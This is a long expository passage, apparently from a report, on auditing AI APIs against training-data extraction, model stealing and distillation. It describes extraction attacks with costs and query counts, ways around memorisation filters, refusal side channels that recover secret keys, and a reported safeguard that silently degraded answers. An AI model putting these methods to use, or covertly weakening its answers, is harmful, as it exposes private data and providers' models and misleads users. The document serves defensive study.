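The span test for sums of unrestricted real numbers was simulatable more than twenty years before the term existed, because it uses only the groups in the queries. But most real data have limits, and there the exact definition of compromise fails in two ways. It is too weak because it permits an answer that narrows a salary to within a dollar. Combined with simulatability, it is also too strict. If every value is between 0 and 100, the sum for any 20 people could be 2,000, which would reveal that each of them has 100. An auditor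 that must consider every possibility would therefore have to refuse every sum, even the first. The same is true of counts of yes-or-no values, because a count could always equal the size of the group.

Kenthapadi and colleagues therefore introduced a probabilistic definition of compromise. It divides the range of values into equal intervals and compares the probability that a person's value lies in each interval before and after the answers. With λ a small number that the database manager chooses, the answers are safe if, for every person and every interval:

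1 − λ ≤ (probability after) / (probability before) ≤ 1/(1 − λ)

Suppose salaries are spread evenly over ten bands, so each band starts with a probability of 10 percent. If λ is 0.2, the answers are allowed to move that probability to between 8 and 12.5 percent. Any larger shift counts as a compromise, even if the user still can't be certain which band the salary is in.

The auditor is also allowed a small probability, at most δ, that a compromise ever occurs during a fixed number of queries. To judge a new sum query, it generates many random data sets that fit the earlier answers. For each one, it calculates the new answer and checks whether that answer would shift the probabilities for any person too far. It refuses if this happens in more than a small share of the samples, and that share must be smaller when the auditor expects more queries. The auditor doesn't use the real data to decide,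 so its decisions are simulatable. A total of 2,000 for 20 people is still possible, but it will almost never appear among the samples, so the auditor no longer has to refuse because of it.

For sums, the data sets that fit the earlier answers form a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), and there are efficient ways to sample from such regions. The proof covers a broad family of distributions, including the uniform and normal. Nabar and colleagues later developed efficient auditors for maxima, and for mixtures of maxima and minima, under both definitions of compromise.

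The probabilistic guarantee makes the strong assumption that the auditor knows the distribution of the data and the user knows nothing more. A user who knows 19 of the 20 values can work out the last one from a sum that the auditor considered safe. Simulatability doesn't help here, because the leak comes from the answer, not from a refusal.

### Refusals that leak a known amount

An auditor can protect privacy even if its decisions depend on the data. A refusal that reveals something may be acceptable, as long as the auditor knows what it reveals and takes that into account.

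In the example with a sum of 15, an auditor could refuse to give the largest value whenever it is 8 or less, and answer otherwise. A refusal then shows that nobody has more than 8, and therefore that nobody has less than −1, but it doesn't determine anyone's value. If the real values are 2, 4 and 9, the user gets an answer that a simulatable auditor would have withheld. But the auditor must remember what its refusals have revealed and include it in every later check.

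Lu, Vaidya and colleagues developed a general method of this kind in *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014). Their auditor works out everything each refusal reveals, then takes this and the earlier answers into account when judging the next query. It handles any mix of sums, maxima, minima and deviations by solving a series of convex optimisation problems.

This approach is more flexible than simulatable auditing, but it depends more on the accuracy of the auditor's model of the user. A simulatable refusal is harmless whatever else the user knows, because it tells them nothing new. If refusals do carry information, the auditor has to calculate all of it correctly, and a small leak may become a large one if the user knows something the auditor isn't aware of. Convex optimisation is also suited to continuous numbers, so it doesn't fit yes-or-no secrets, which were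 already the hardest to audit.

### Leaking the secret or leaking the detector

In all these examples, the refusal leaks what the auditor was protecting. A refusal can also leak information about the auditor itself, such as which requests it flags as suspicious or how many it allows. The difference matters for AI companies because simulatable auditing prevents only the first kind of leak.

Defending against training-data extraction tends to lead to the first kind of refusal. A memorisation filter blocks answers that repeat protected training text, so it has to compare each answer with that text, and its decision depends on the secret. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that a block can therefore confirm that a passage was in the training data.

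With model stealing, the danger is mostly of the second kind. A detector that judges customers only by their queries doesn't use the model's parameters, so its refusals reveal nothing about those parameters. A provider could create a leak of the first kind by basing refusals on the model's internal state, for example by withholding an answer whenever the model is nearly undecided between two options. Each refusal would then identify an input on which the model is nearly undecided, which would help anyone trying to copy the model.

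Distillation involves almost only the second kind. A skill has no single value that a refusal could expose, and a refused request gives the distiller nothing to train on. The distiller does learn that the request, or the account, looked suspicious. A ban gives similar feedback, and Anthropic found that when it banned one account in a network of resellers, a new one replaced it.

Simulatable auditing may make this second leak worse. Its guarantee assumes that users know the rule and can predict every refusal. This is harmless for a database, because the rule blocks every combination of queries that counts as a compromise, so knowing it only helps users plan queries that are safe to answer. A distillation detector relies on inexact signs such as volume and repetition, so anyone who could predict its decisions would also know which campaigns it misses. A provider therefore has a good reason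 to keep its detector secret.

Anthropic faced this problem in June 2026 with a safeguard against using its Claude Fable 5 model to develop advanced AI. According to Fortune (2026), the model at first still responded to such requests, but with "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" that users could not see. Anthropic estimated that these interventions would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

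AI researchers objected, and the company reversed its decision within days. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that flagged requests would now go openly to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Anthropic explained its original choice: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust." Making them robust takes time, and the company had wanted to release the model quickly. It also thought that invisible safeguards could be targeted more narrowly and cause very few false alarms, but it now called its choice the wrong tradeoff.

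An invisible safeguard reveals less about the detector, but customers flagged by mistake receive worse work and have no reason to distrust it. A customer who can measure the quality of the answers may still notice the drop.

Refusals can also reveal other customers' activity. An auditor can guard against collusion by treating all users as one person, but the argument for simulatable auditing then assumes that each user knows the whole shared history. If Bob asks for x1 + x3 on his first visit and the auditor refuses, he learns nothing about the values, but he learns that somebody else has asked about these people. Database researchers could treat the history as public, but an AI company's customers expect their prompts to stay private.

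Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated this leak with a detector for a different kind of attack, in which someone submits many slight variations of an image to find one that a classifier gets wrong. The detector stored a fingerprint of every image from every user and rejected any new image that closely resembled an earlier one. Simulated users submitted half of a set of 2,000 images, and the researchers identified that half without error from the rejections alone. They argue that detectors for model stealing would leak in a similar way if they pooled queries across users. None pooled queries at the time, so all of them were vulnerable to an attacker with several accounts. The researchers suggest reducing the leak by rejecting an image only after a randomly chosen number of similar ones, but they did not test this.

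## Can auditing stop training data from being extracted?

Memorised text is the closest thing an AI company has to the records in a statistical database, because the company can check its model's answers against the texts it trained on. But a database auditor can work out mathematically what a user can deduce, because the database's answers are sums and maxima. A language model answers in free text, which can reveal a record whole, in pieces or reworded.

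### What researchers have extracted

Researchers usually count a passage as extracted when a model outputs at least 50 tokens of its training text, about 37 words, verbatim. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, chose that threshold after comparing a large training set with news articles written later. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that length to be safe.

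In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered 600 passages of training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and checked them by hand with web searches. Nasr and colleagues later automated the checking with nine terabytes of web text and recovered more than 10,000 passages from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for $200. The passages included personal details of dozens of people.

Under ordinary questioning, only 0.02 percent of the model's output belonged to copied passages. The attack raised that rate about 150-fold, using prompts unrelated to the copied text. Checking the answers could have caught the attack, but a search for protected text in the prompts would have missed it.

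More recent work has recovered whole books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied only a book's opening words and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, their best runs gave these results:

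| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Follow-up requests | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

The researchers tuned the settings separately for each model, so the table can't be used to rank them. The book it covers was also unusually well memorised. Most of their experiments recovered 10 percent of a book or less, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of four books, two of them still in copyright. The same procedure failed on a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, which suggests the models were recalling text rather than guessing it.

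A paperback costs much less than $120, so few people would pirate a novel this way. This reasoning doesn't apply to private text, which nobody can buy elsewhere.

These attacks would stand out in a log. Gemini and Grok complied straight away, but Claude and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers had sent 258 and 5,179 variations of a request, respectively. The researchers then sent a long run of requests, each asking for a little more of the same book. The safeguards mostly failed to stop this, and Ahmed and colleagues found that the length of each reply affected whether they were triggered. A filter that checks each reply separately is like a database auditor with no memory. An auditor that combined one account's replies and compared them with the book could have detected the copying early. If the attacker spread the requests over colluding accounts, the auditor would have to combine replies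 across accounts too.

### Memorised text that nobody can get out

Limits on the number of requests help prevent extraction because a model can store a passage in its parameters and still be extremely unlikely to output it in response to any one request.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model whose parameters anyone can download. They calculated how likely the model was to reproduce each passage of a book, given the 50 tokens before it. For comparison, they used a newer book by the same author, which the model couldn't have seen. They counted a passage from the older book as memorised if the model was more likely to produce it than any original passage in the newer one.

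By this test the model had memorised 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 percent of the book could be extracted word for word, with 95 percent probability, within 100,000 attempts per passage. Some memorised passages are impractical to extract. If a passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹, an attacker needs about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for the same 95 percent chance. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

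A provider can therefore protect part of what its model has memorised by stopping customers from repeating a request thousands of times. The protection depends on what else customers can do. People who have the model's parameters can search for likely continuations far more efficiently than by repeated sampling, but the interfaces that Ahmed and colleagues used didn't allow this kind of search.

Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples. This can weaken the model's refusals and lead it to output memorised text, but it is unclear how much. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on novels and reported that the models could then reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of a book that was not in the fine-tuning data.

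In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) argues convincingly that this figure is not valid evidence. The figure includes matches as short as five words, pooled from 100 attempts at every excerpt, and the prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages. In 24 of the 243 results, the reported coverage was between 20 and 51 percent even though no single attempt reproduced more than 20 words in a row. The longest real match was around 460 words, so the models had certainly memorised something. Cooper also thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could expose huge amounts of memorised text, but the experiment didn't measure that.

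### How a memorisation filter works

By 2022 GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, offered a memorisation filter that blocked suggestions if they shared roughly 150 characters with public code.

In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a stricter filter that runs while the model is writing. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether the sequence formed by that token and the nine before it appears in the training data. If it does, the filter blocks the token and the model chooses another.

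To search quickly, the filter uses a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a stored sequence but occasionally returns a false match. Storage is not much of an obstacle. For a training set of about 800 gigabytes, the table took up 1.6 gigabytes when it held only sequences that recur in the data, and would have taken up 40.5 gigabytes with every sequence.

The filter guarantees only that no stored sequence comes out word for word, so changing one token in every ten is enough to get a passage through. Ippolito and colleagues saw models produce nearly identical text with a misspelling, different spacing or "&" in place of "and", without being asked to change anything. Customers can also request the text in a slightly different style, and a capable model will recite it with that change throughout. When the researchers counted close copies as well as exact ones, they found up to twice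 as many memorised passages, although they warn that their measure of closeness counts some passages wrongly and misses others.

Stricter matching catches shorter leaks but also blocks a lot of innocent writing. Cooper and colleagues tested an open model, OLMo 2 32B, on passages from Wikipedia. It correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54 percent of passages from its training data, but also for about 1.84 percent of passages written after its training ended. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent. Short matches are thus often just predictable English. A filter that requires 50 matching tokens would block far less innocent writing, but it would miss shorter secrets, such as phone numbers.

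A filter could compare meaning instead of wording. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that such comparisons find leaks that string matching misses. But a model that has learned a fact from a document will express the same meaning as the document when it states that fact. The similarity score may therefore be the same for the date of a battle, which customers expect the model to provide, and for somebody's diagnosis, which the provider should block however the model words it.

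### What a blocked answer reveals

If a filter blocks all training text, any text that gets through can't have been in the training data. But a passage that doesn't appear wasn't necessarily blocked, since the model may have been unlikely to generate it anyway. Debenedetti and colleagues solved this by making the passage much more likely than any other output. If it still didn't appear, the filter had almost certainly blocked it because it was in the training data.

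They used the same weakness to date Copilot's training data. Copilot's filter blocked much of a popular public project's older code but let Copilot reproduce code added after October 2021, so GitHub had probably last collected data that month. This information was harmless, but it leaked even though GitHub had kept the filter's design secret.

In a second experiment, the researchers recovered the secrets themselves. They gave GPT-Neo, a family of small open models, a filter containing the models' training data plus 1,000 private cryptographic keys, the secret strings that computers use to prove their identity. The models had not been trained on the keys, but the researchers still recovered about 90 percent of them, with an average of around 340,000 queries. The filter reacted to short sequences, so the researchers could confirm each key piece by piece instead of guessing it whole. The success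 rate was almost identical for models with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters, as one would expect if the leak came from the filter.

A filter can therefore expose a secret that the model itself would never have revealed. Auditing the query stream might help protect the keys, since extracting each one takes about four days of very repetitive requests at one query a second. It would help much less against someone checking whether a company trained on a particular document, because that can take just a few queries.

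### What a simulatable filter would need

A memorisation filter is not simulatable, because its refusals depend on the training data as well as on what the customer already knows. Silently replacing blocked words doesn't help, because a customer who expected a certain continuation can see that it is missing.

Under the strictest version of simulatability, the filter would have to consider every training set the company might have used. Almost any sentence could have been in one of them, so the filter would have to block almost everything. Database researchers avoided the same problem by assuming a known probability distribution for the data, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a company is to have collected any given set of documents.

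A more practical filter would use a list that doesn't depend on the training data. For books, it could block long passages from everything in a public catalogue, whether or not the company had trained on it. For personal information, it could block anything formatted like a phone number or a private key. Being on the list would then reveal nothing about the training set. But the filter would also hinder a student quoting a novel, a programmer who needs a dummy key and a customer looking for a library's phone number. A public catalogue also couldn't protect private documents, because including them would make their text public.

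Even this filter would not be fully simulatable, because it acts only when the model is about to write something on the list. If it blocks a page of a novel after an unrelated question, the customer can infer that the model had memorised that page. The provider could avoid this by judging requests alone, but such a rule would have missed the attack on ChatGPT, because the prompts were unrelated to the text they produced.

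For published books, the small leak from checking answers seems acceptable. It may embarrass the company or help a copyright holder in court, but the text is already public. For medical records or private keys, it is safer to keep the text out of both the model and the filter.

### Removing duplicates

Models are much more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so developers commonly remove repeated documents before training. This reduces the risk for those passages, but a model may still memorise a passage that appears only once.

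Removing duplicates from the training data does not always reduce the total amount of memorised text. Nasr and colleagues compared two sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models, each trained with and without duplicates. At the larger size, copied passages made up 0.596 percent of the output of the model trained without duplicates and 0.548 percent of the output of the model trained with them. The smaller models showed a similar difference.

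Removing duplicates can also leak information, because one document can determine whether others stay in the training set. An attacker who can add to the training data can plant near-copies of a document and later test whether the model learned them. If it did not, the original was probably in the training set. In an experiment with images, Debenedetti and colleagues used this method to identify 98 percent of the images in the training set, while wrongly flagging 0.01 percent of those that were not. They still recommend removing duplicates, because they consider the privacy risks of leaving them in too serious to accept.

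### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much any one record can affect the output. Ordinary training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to fit batches of examples. Private training also caps how much each example can contribute to an adjustment and adds random noise to the sum of the contributions. Large batches help because the noise is then small compared with what the examples have in common.

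Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a billion-parameter model that Google trained in this way from the start, using batches of about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. For any one sequence, the guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Apart from the tiny allowance for δ, including a sequence in the training data can therefore make any outcome at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely.

Google then tested the model on roughly a million training samples, giving it 50 tokens from each and checking whether it produced the next 50. Google found no memorised text, exact or approximate, whereas every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had memorised a detectable amount.

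This guarantee doesn't depend on the query stream. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that further calculations on the output of a differentially private procedure can't weaken its protection. Here the output is the model. The developer uses the whole privacy budget during training, so customers can ask any number of questions from any number of accounts without using more of it. Queries therefore don't have to be rationed, as they do when a private database answers them one by one.

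VaultGemma's privacy protection lowers its quality. It scored 39.09 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, against 61.04 for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 11.24 against 39.75. Some of the gap may come from VaultGemma's older training recipe. Google judged VaultGemma about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

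*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found a similar loss of accuracy in longer answers. VaultGemma's average factual accuracy was 43.2 percent on questions about AI and 39.5 percent on science, compared with 51.9 and 50.4 percent for Gemma 3. One likely reason is that rare facts, like private records, appear in only a few documents, and the training procedure limits the influence of each.

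Differential privacy reduces a model's quality less when developers apply it only to later stages of training. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports quality comparable to ordinary training when a developer protects only preference data, the human judgements about which of two answers is better. But this does not protect the web pages and books the model has already learned from, which make up most of its training data.

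Other parts of the system can also undo the guarantee. A filter that consults the original training data undoes it because a single document can determine whether the filter blocks an answer. Less obviously, removing duplicates before private training can undo it too. In another experiment with images, Debenedetti and colleagues planted 256 near-copies of one image, so that its presence determined whether deduplication removed the copies. Training with a nominal ε of 1 then had a true ε of at least 7.5, which raises the limit on how much more likely an outcome can become from 2.7 times to at least about 1,800 times.

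### Why records are protected and skills are not

The guarantee weakens when text is repeated. If the same text appears in k sequences, the limit for all of them together rises from e^ε to e^(kε). *VaultGemma* notes that the training mixture could include a document up to seven times and that each copy counts separately. With seven copies the limit is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, so the guarantee offers almost no protection for that text, even if the model doesn't memorise it in practice. The full guarantee therefore covers only text that appears once, such as a private letter, and practically none of it remains for a famous paragraph quoted on thousands of websites.

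Training data repeats skills far more often than any one paragraph. A model would learn to write a sorting program even if any one example were missing, so differential privacy doesn't stop a distiller from copying that skill. The noise added for privacy may make the model less capable and therefore less worth distilling, but honest customers get the same weaker model.

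## How many answers does it take to copy a model or a skill?

Private training doesn't protect skills, so a provider that wants to keep them has to limit each customer to too few answers to copy anything important. Researchers can calculate that limit exactly for some simple models. Published experiments on distillation suggest anything from a hundred answers to several hundred thousand, depending largely on what the distiller's own model can already do.

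### Small models have an exact budget

Before large language models, companies sold access to much smaller ones. A common type is logistic regression, which takes d numbers about a case, such as a loan applicant's income and debts, and returns the probability of some outcome. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wdxd + b))

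The secret is the d weights and the constant. A customer who receives the exact probability can reverse the conversion, because ln(p / (1 − p)) equals the total, so each answer gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns.

Suppose the model has two inputs. For the inputs 0 and 0 it returns 0.269, which converts to −1, so b is −1. For 1 and 0 it returns 0.731, which converts to 1, so w1 is 2. At this point w2 could still be any number. For 0 and 1 it returns 0.119, which converts to −2, so w2 is −1, and the customer has the whole model.

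Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, pointed out that d + 1 answers are necessary and sufficient if no query repeats information from the others. They tested this on models trained on public data and recovered every one, with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. At Google's prices at the time, copying each model would have cost less than ten cents. The size of the training set made no difference, so a model that was expensive to train cost no more to copy.

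An auditor could detect this kind of compromise with almost the same span test that works for database sums. But the resulting budget is useless, because any customer who wants more than d + 1 predictions will exceed it. A model with 40 inputs would have to stop answering a customer after 40 predictions. The auditor also can't look for signs of adaptation, because the attack doesn't adapt to earlier answers. Its random inputs may look different from real customers' inputs, though.

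The number of queries needed to copy a model exactly is a poor guide to how many an approximate copy needs. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked a small neural network with 2,225 parameters. Their copy agreed with the original on 99.96 percent of test cases after 11,125 queries, and on 98.17 percent after 1,112. A provider that cut customers off at one query per parameter would not have prevented the less accurate copy, which took about half that many.

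The number also depends on how much each answer contains. When the service returned only a category, such as "approve" or "reject", Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries, but their copies still agreed with the originals more than 99 percent of the time.

A provider could distort its answers instead. In *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, Xian, Hong and Ding (2022) analysed a service that answers some inputs at random. Under their assumptions, if this makes 5 percent of honest customers' answers wrong, the copy also disagrees with the original in 5 percent of cases on average. Better-chosen distortions can hurt the copier more. In one of their simulations, 98 percent of the answers honest customers received were correct, while the copy was 90 percent accurate. That is a modest advantage, and the copy would still be useful for many purposes.

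### The last layer of a language model

*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, estimates that solving for a model's parameters takes one to four queries per parameter. At that rate, a language model with 100 billion parameters would require 100 to 400 billion queries. But the known methods don't work on such models, partly because some of them require changing the input by tiny amounts, which an attacker can't do with prompts made of tokens.

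The last layer is an exception. It converts a list of h numbers, computed by the earlier layers, into a score for each of the l tokens in the model's vocabulary. Higher scores mean likelier tokens. The layer is a matrix W with l rows and h columns, and the scores for a prompt are:

scores(prompt) = W × g(prompt)

Here g(prompt) is the list of h numbers. The model's width, h, is much smaller than its vocabulary. The first Llama models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

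Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the same h columns. In a toy model with four tokens and a width of two, one prompt might give the scores (1, 1, 2, 1) and another (2, 1, 3, 3). Every other list must be a combination of these two. A third prompt might give (3, 2, 5, 4), which is their sum. Someone who collects enough lists will find that no more than two are independent, and can conclude that the width is two.

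*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to real models. On an open model with a width of 2,048, the number of independent lists stopped growing at about 2,048. The lists also reveal W, up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix. That matrix can't be recovered because a change in the earlier layers could cancel it exactly, leaving every output the same.

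Commercial services didn't return full lists of scores. OpenAI's API returned probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, but it also had a feature called logit bias, which let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. By combining the two features, the researchers could bring a few tokens at a time into view and reconstruct the whole list. With OpenAI's permission, they tried this on several of its models:

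| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed the widths. It asked the researchers not to publish the GPT-3.5 widths, and the researchers chose not to extract those models' last layers. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently found the same weakness and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000.

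The last layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama, it has about 131 million parameters, or 2 percent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the next layer, because the earlier layers are not linear, and they knew of no immediate practical use for what they had extracted.

### Why providers changed the interface

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after the researchers warned them. Auditing might have seemed a reasonable alternative, because the attack needs at least h scores for each prompt, and an ordinary customer would rarely want thousands of scores for the same prompt.

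Carlini and colleagues considered limiting the number of logit-bias queries for each prompt but found several drawbacks. If the provider based the limit on the model's true width, its refusals would reveal that width. The provider would also have to store every customer's queries. To stop an attacker with several accounts, it would have to count all customers' queries together, which would create the privacy leak that Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated.

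A change to the interface applies to every account, so the provider doesn't need to know who is asking or why. It inconveniences some customers, because logit bias has legitimate uses, such as keeping a model's output to a required format. A provider can reduce the inconvenience by allowing each feature separately. The attack is about ten times as expensive without the probabilities.

Such changes may not be enough to prevent extraction. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models still expose the scores of the 20 most likely tokens. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) finds that, in services that still offer logit bias, rounding in the computer's arithmetic can reveal the absolute level of the scores. Ordinarily an attacker can learn only the differences between scores, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves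 the probabilities unchanged. The paper uses this leak to reconstruct a version of the last layer.

### Early imitation copied style

The last layer leaked through features that most customers don't need. Distillers, however, collect ordinary answers, which a provider can't remove from its interface. The number of answers they need has been in dispute since 2023, when developers began training small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reporting that the models nearly matched its quality.

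In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested these reports on models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models scored no better than before their imitation training, and sometimes worse, even as the researchers added more data. The models had learned to write confident, well-organised answers that were often wrong.

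ChatGPT had acquired its knowledge during pretraining, its initial training on vast amounts of text, and the imitation data was perhaps a thousand times smaller. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying ChatGPT broadly would take a far larger and more varied set of answers, much closer to the scale of pretraining. Copying a narrow skill was much easier. After training on about 6,000 factual questions and answers, all generated by ChatGPT, the models came close to its accuracy on questions of that kind.

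No query budget would have stopped the researchers from collecting their broad data set. It contained about 50,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a public website, along with other published answers, and the researchers gathered it without querying ChatGPT themselves. An auditor at OpenAI would have seen only the original users, none of whom needed to be distilling anything.

### From a thousand examples to 800,000

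The 2023 warning looks less reassuring now that models write out their reasoning. A reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards its final answer, shows another model how to solve a problem as well as the solution.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. They compared the trained model with the original Qwen model and with other models of the same size also trained on traces. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

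| Model | Source of the traces | Examples | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 0 | 26.7% | 49.0% |
| s1 | Gemini | 1,000 | 50.0% | 56.6% |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B | 17,000 | 43.3% | 56.8% |
| Bespoke-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | 63.3% | 58.1% |
| R1-distill | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 62.1% |

The first thousand examples nearly doubled the AIME score. The two models trained on 17,000 examples differ by 20 points, so the source and quality of the traces matter as well as their number. AIME has only 30 problems, which makes small differences unreliable.

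Choosing the examples well made a large difference. Training on a random thousand from the same collection gave an AIME score of only 36.7 percent, while training on all 59,000 gave 53.3 percent, not substantially better than the chosen thousand. But the researchers had requested traces for all 59,000 questions before choosing, so an auditor at Google could have counted 59,000 requests for a training set of 1,000. A distiller could send fewer requests by choosing more of the questions before asking for answers.

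The traces didn't all have to be correct. Muennighoff and colleagues' grader marked only 53.6 percent of the thousand solutions correct, so a provider can't assume that an answer with mistakes is safe to release.

At the other end of the table, the Chinese company DeepSeek used 800,000 answers to distil its own R1 model into smaller ones. Because it owned R1, it had no reason to limit the number of answers, so 800,000 is not a minimum. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek found that its distilled models outperformed small models it had trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the successful attempts. Distillation can copy a skill produced by such training without repeating the attempts. For a large model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 10,400 training steps with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts.

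Newer projects cover the same wide range. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) compares training sets from one of its teachers, ranging from 519 carefully selected answers to 239,592 unselected ones. *Compress-Distill* (2026) collected 283,335 correct traces from a single open model, mostly about mathematics and medicine. The traces total about 700 million tokens, which would cost around $28,000 at the list price of Claude Fable 5.2, not counting the prompts and incorrect answers. On the much narrower task of fraud detection, *Autonomous Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Graph-Based Fraud Detection* (2026) found that the first stage of training stopped improving after about a hundred examples, though a later stage still benefited from more.

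The contents of each answer matter. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small Llama model on grade-school maths problems. Training on questions and final answers alone raised its score from 0.76 to 3.43 percent, while training on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash raised it to between 52 and 55 percent. On a harder set of problems, Gemini's traces improved the score by less than one point over final answers alone, and Claude's by about five. Counting answers without examining their contents would miss most of these differences.

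### Bringing out a skill and teaching a new one

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that a thousand examples were enough for their model because its pretraining had already included a great deal of reasoning, so the examples only activated an ability it had. Gudibande and colleagues, who found that 100,000 examples didn't help, used weaker models and tested for knowledge that those models lacked.

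*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) compared the two situations using the same set of grade-school maths problems. One student (the model that learns from another's answers) could already solve about a third of them, while the other could solve only 3.5 percent.

| Student | Starting score | Maths prompts | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
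| Qwen2.5-0.5B | About 34% | 100 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | About 34% | 300 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | About 34% | 900 | 8.6 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 3.5% | 1,000 | 7.5 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 3.5% | 3,000 | 10.4 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 3.5% | 10,000 | 15.9 |

The Qwen student made its full gain with 100 prompts, and its three results differ by no more than training runs normally do. Khilar calls this elicitation and thinks the student mainly learned how to set out its answers. More prompts didn't help a larger Qwen student on harder problems either. It gained 12.0 points from 1,000 prompts and 11.6 from 4,000.

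The SmolLM2 student kept improving, which Khilar calls extraction. It gained 7.5 points from its first 1,000 prompts, about 1.5 points per thousand from the next 2,000, and about 0.8 points per thousand from the 7,000 after that. The curve has no threshold where an auditor could set a limit. The distiller also gains most per answer at the start, when the auditor has the least evidence.

These numbers come from very small models. Khilar trained the SmolLM2 student only twice at each size and took the answers from existing data sets instead of a live model. The test had 400 problems, so 7.5 points means 30 more correct answers. The distinction between the two situations is probably more reliable than the exact curve, since it also fits the 2023 and 2025 results.

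A provider might reasonably worry less about elicitation, because if a hundred worked examples are enough, the distiller could write them by hand and no audit could prevent it. Extraction matters more, and fortunately it takes more answers. But the provider can't tell from the queries which is happening, because that depends on a student model it has never seen. Database auditors had the same problem with overlap limits, since the safe number of queries depended on how many values the user already knew.

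Zhao and colleagues write that current theory can't quantify the fundamental limits of how far a model can be extracted under different constraints. A provider that sets a threshold for the number of answers must therefore base it on experiments with particular student models and skills, and those results may not hold for another student model.

### One shared budget or many separate ones

If a provider settles on a number anyway, such as the 1,000 maths answers that gave the SmolLM2 student its first 7.5 points, it must then decide which users' answers to count together. The safe rule for databases was to treat all users as one person.

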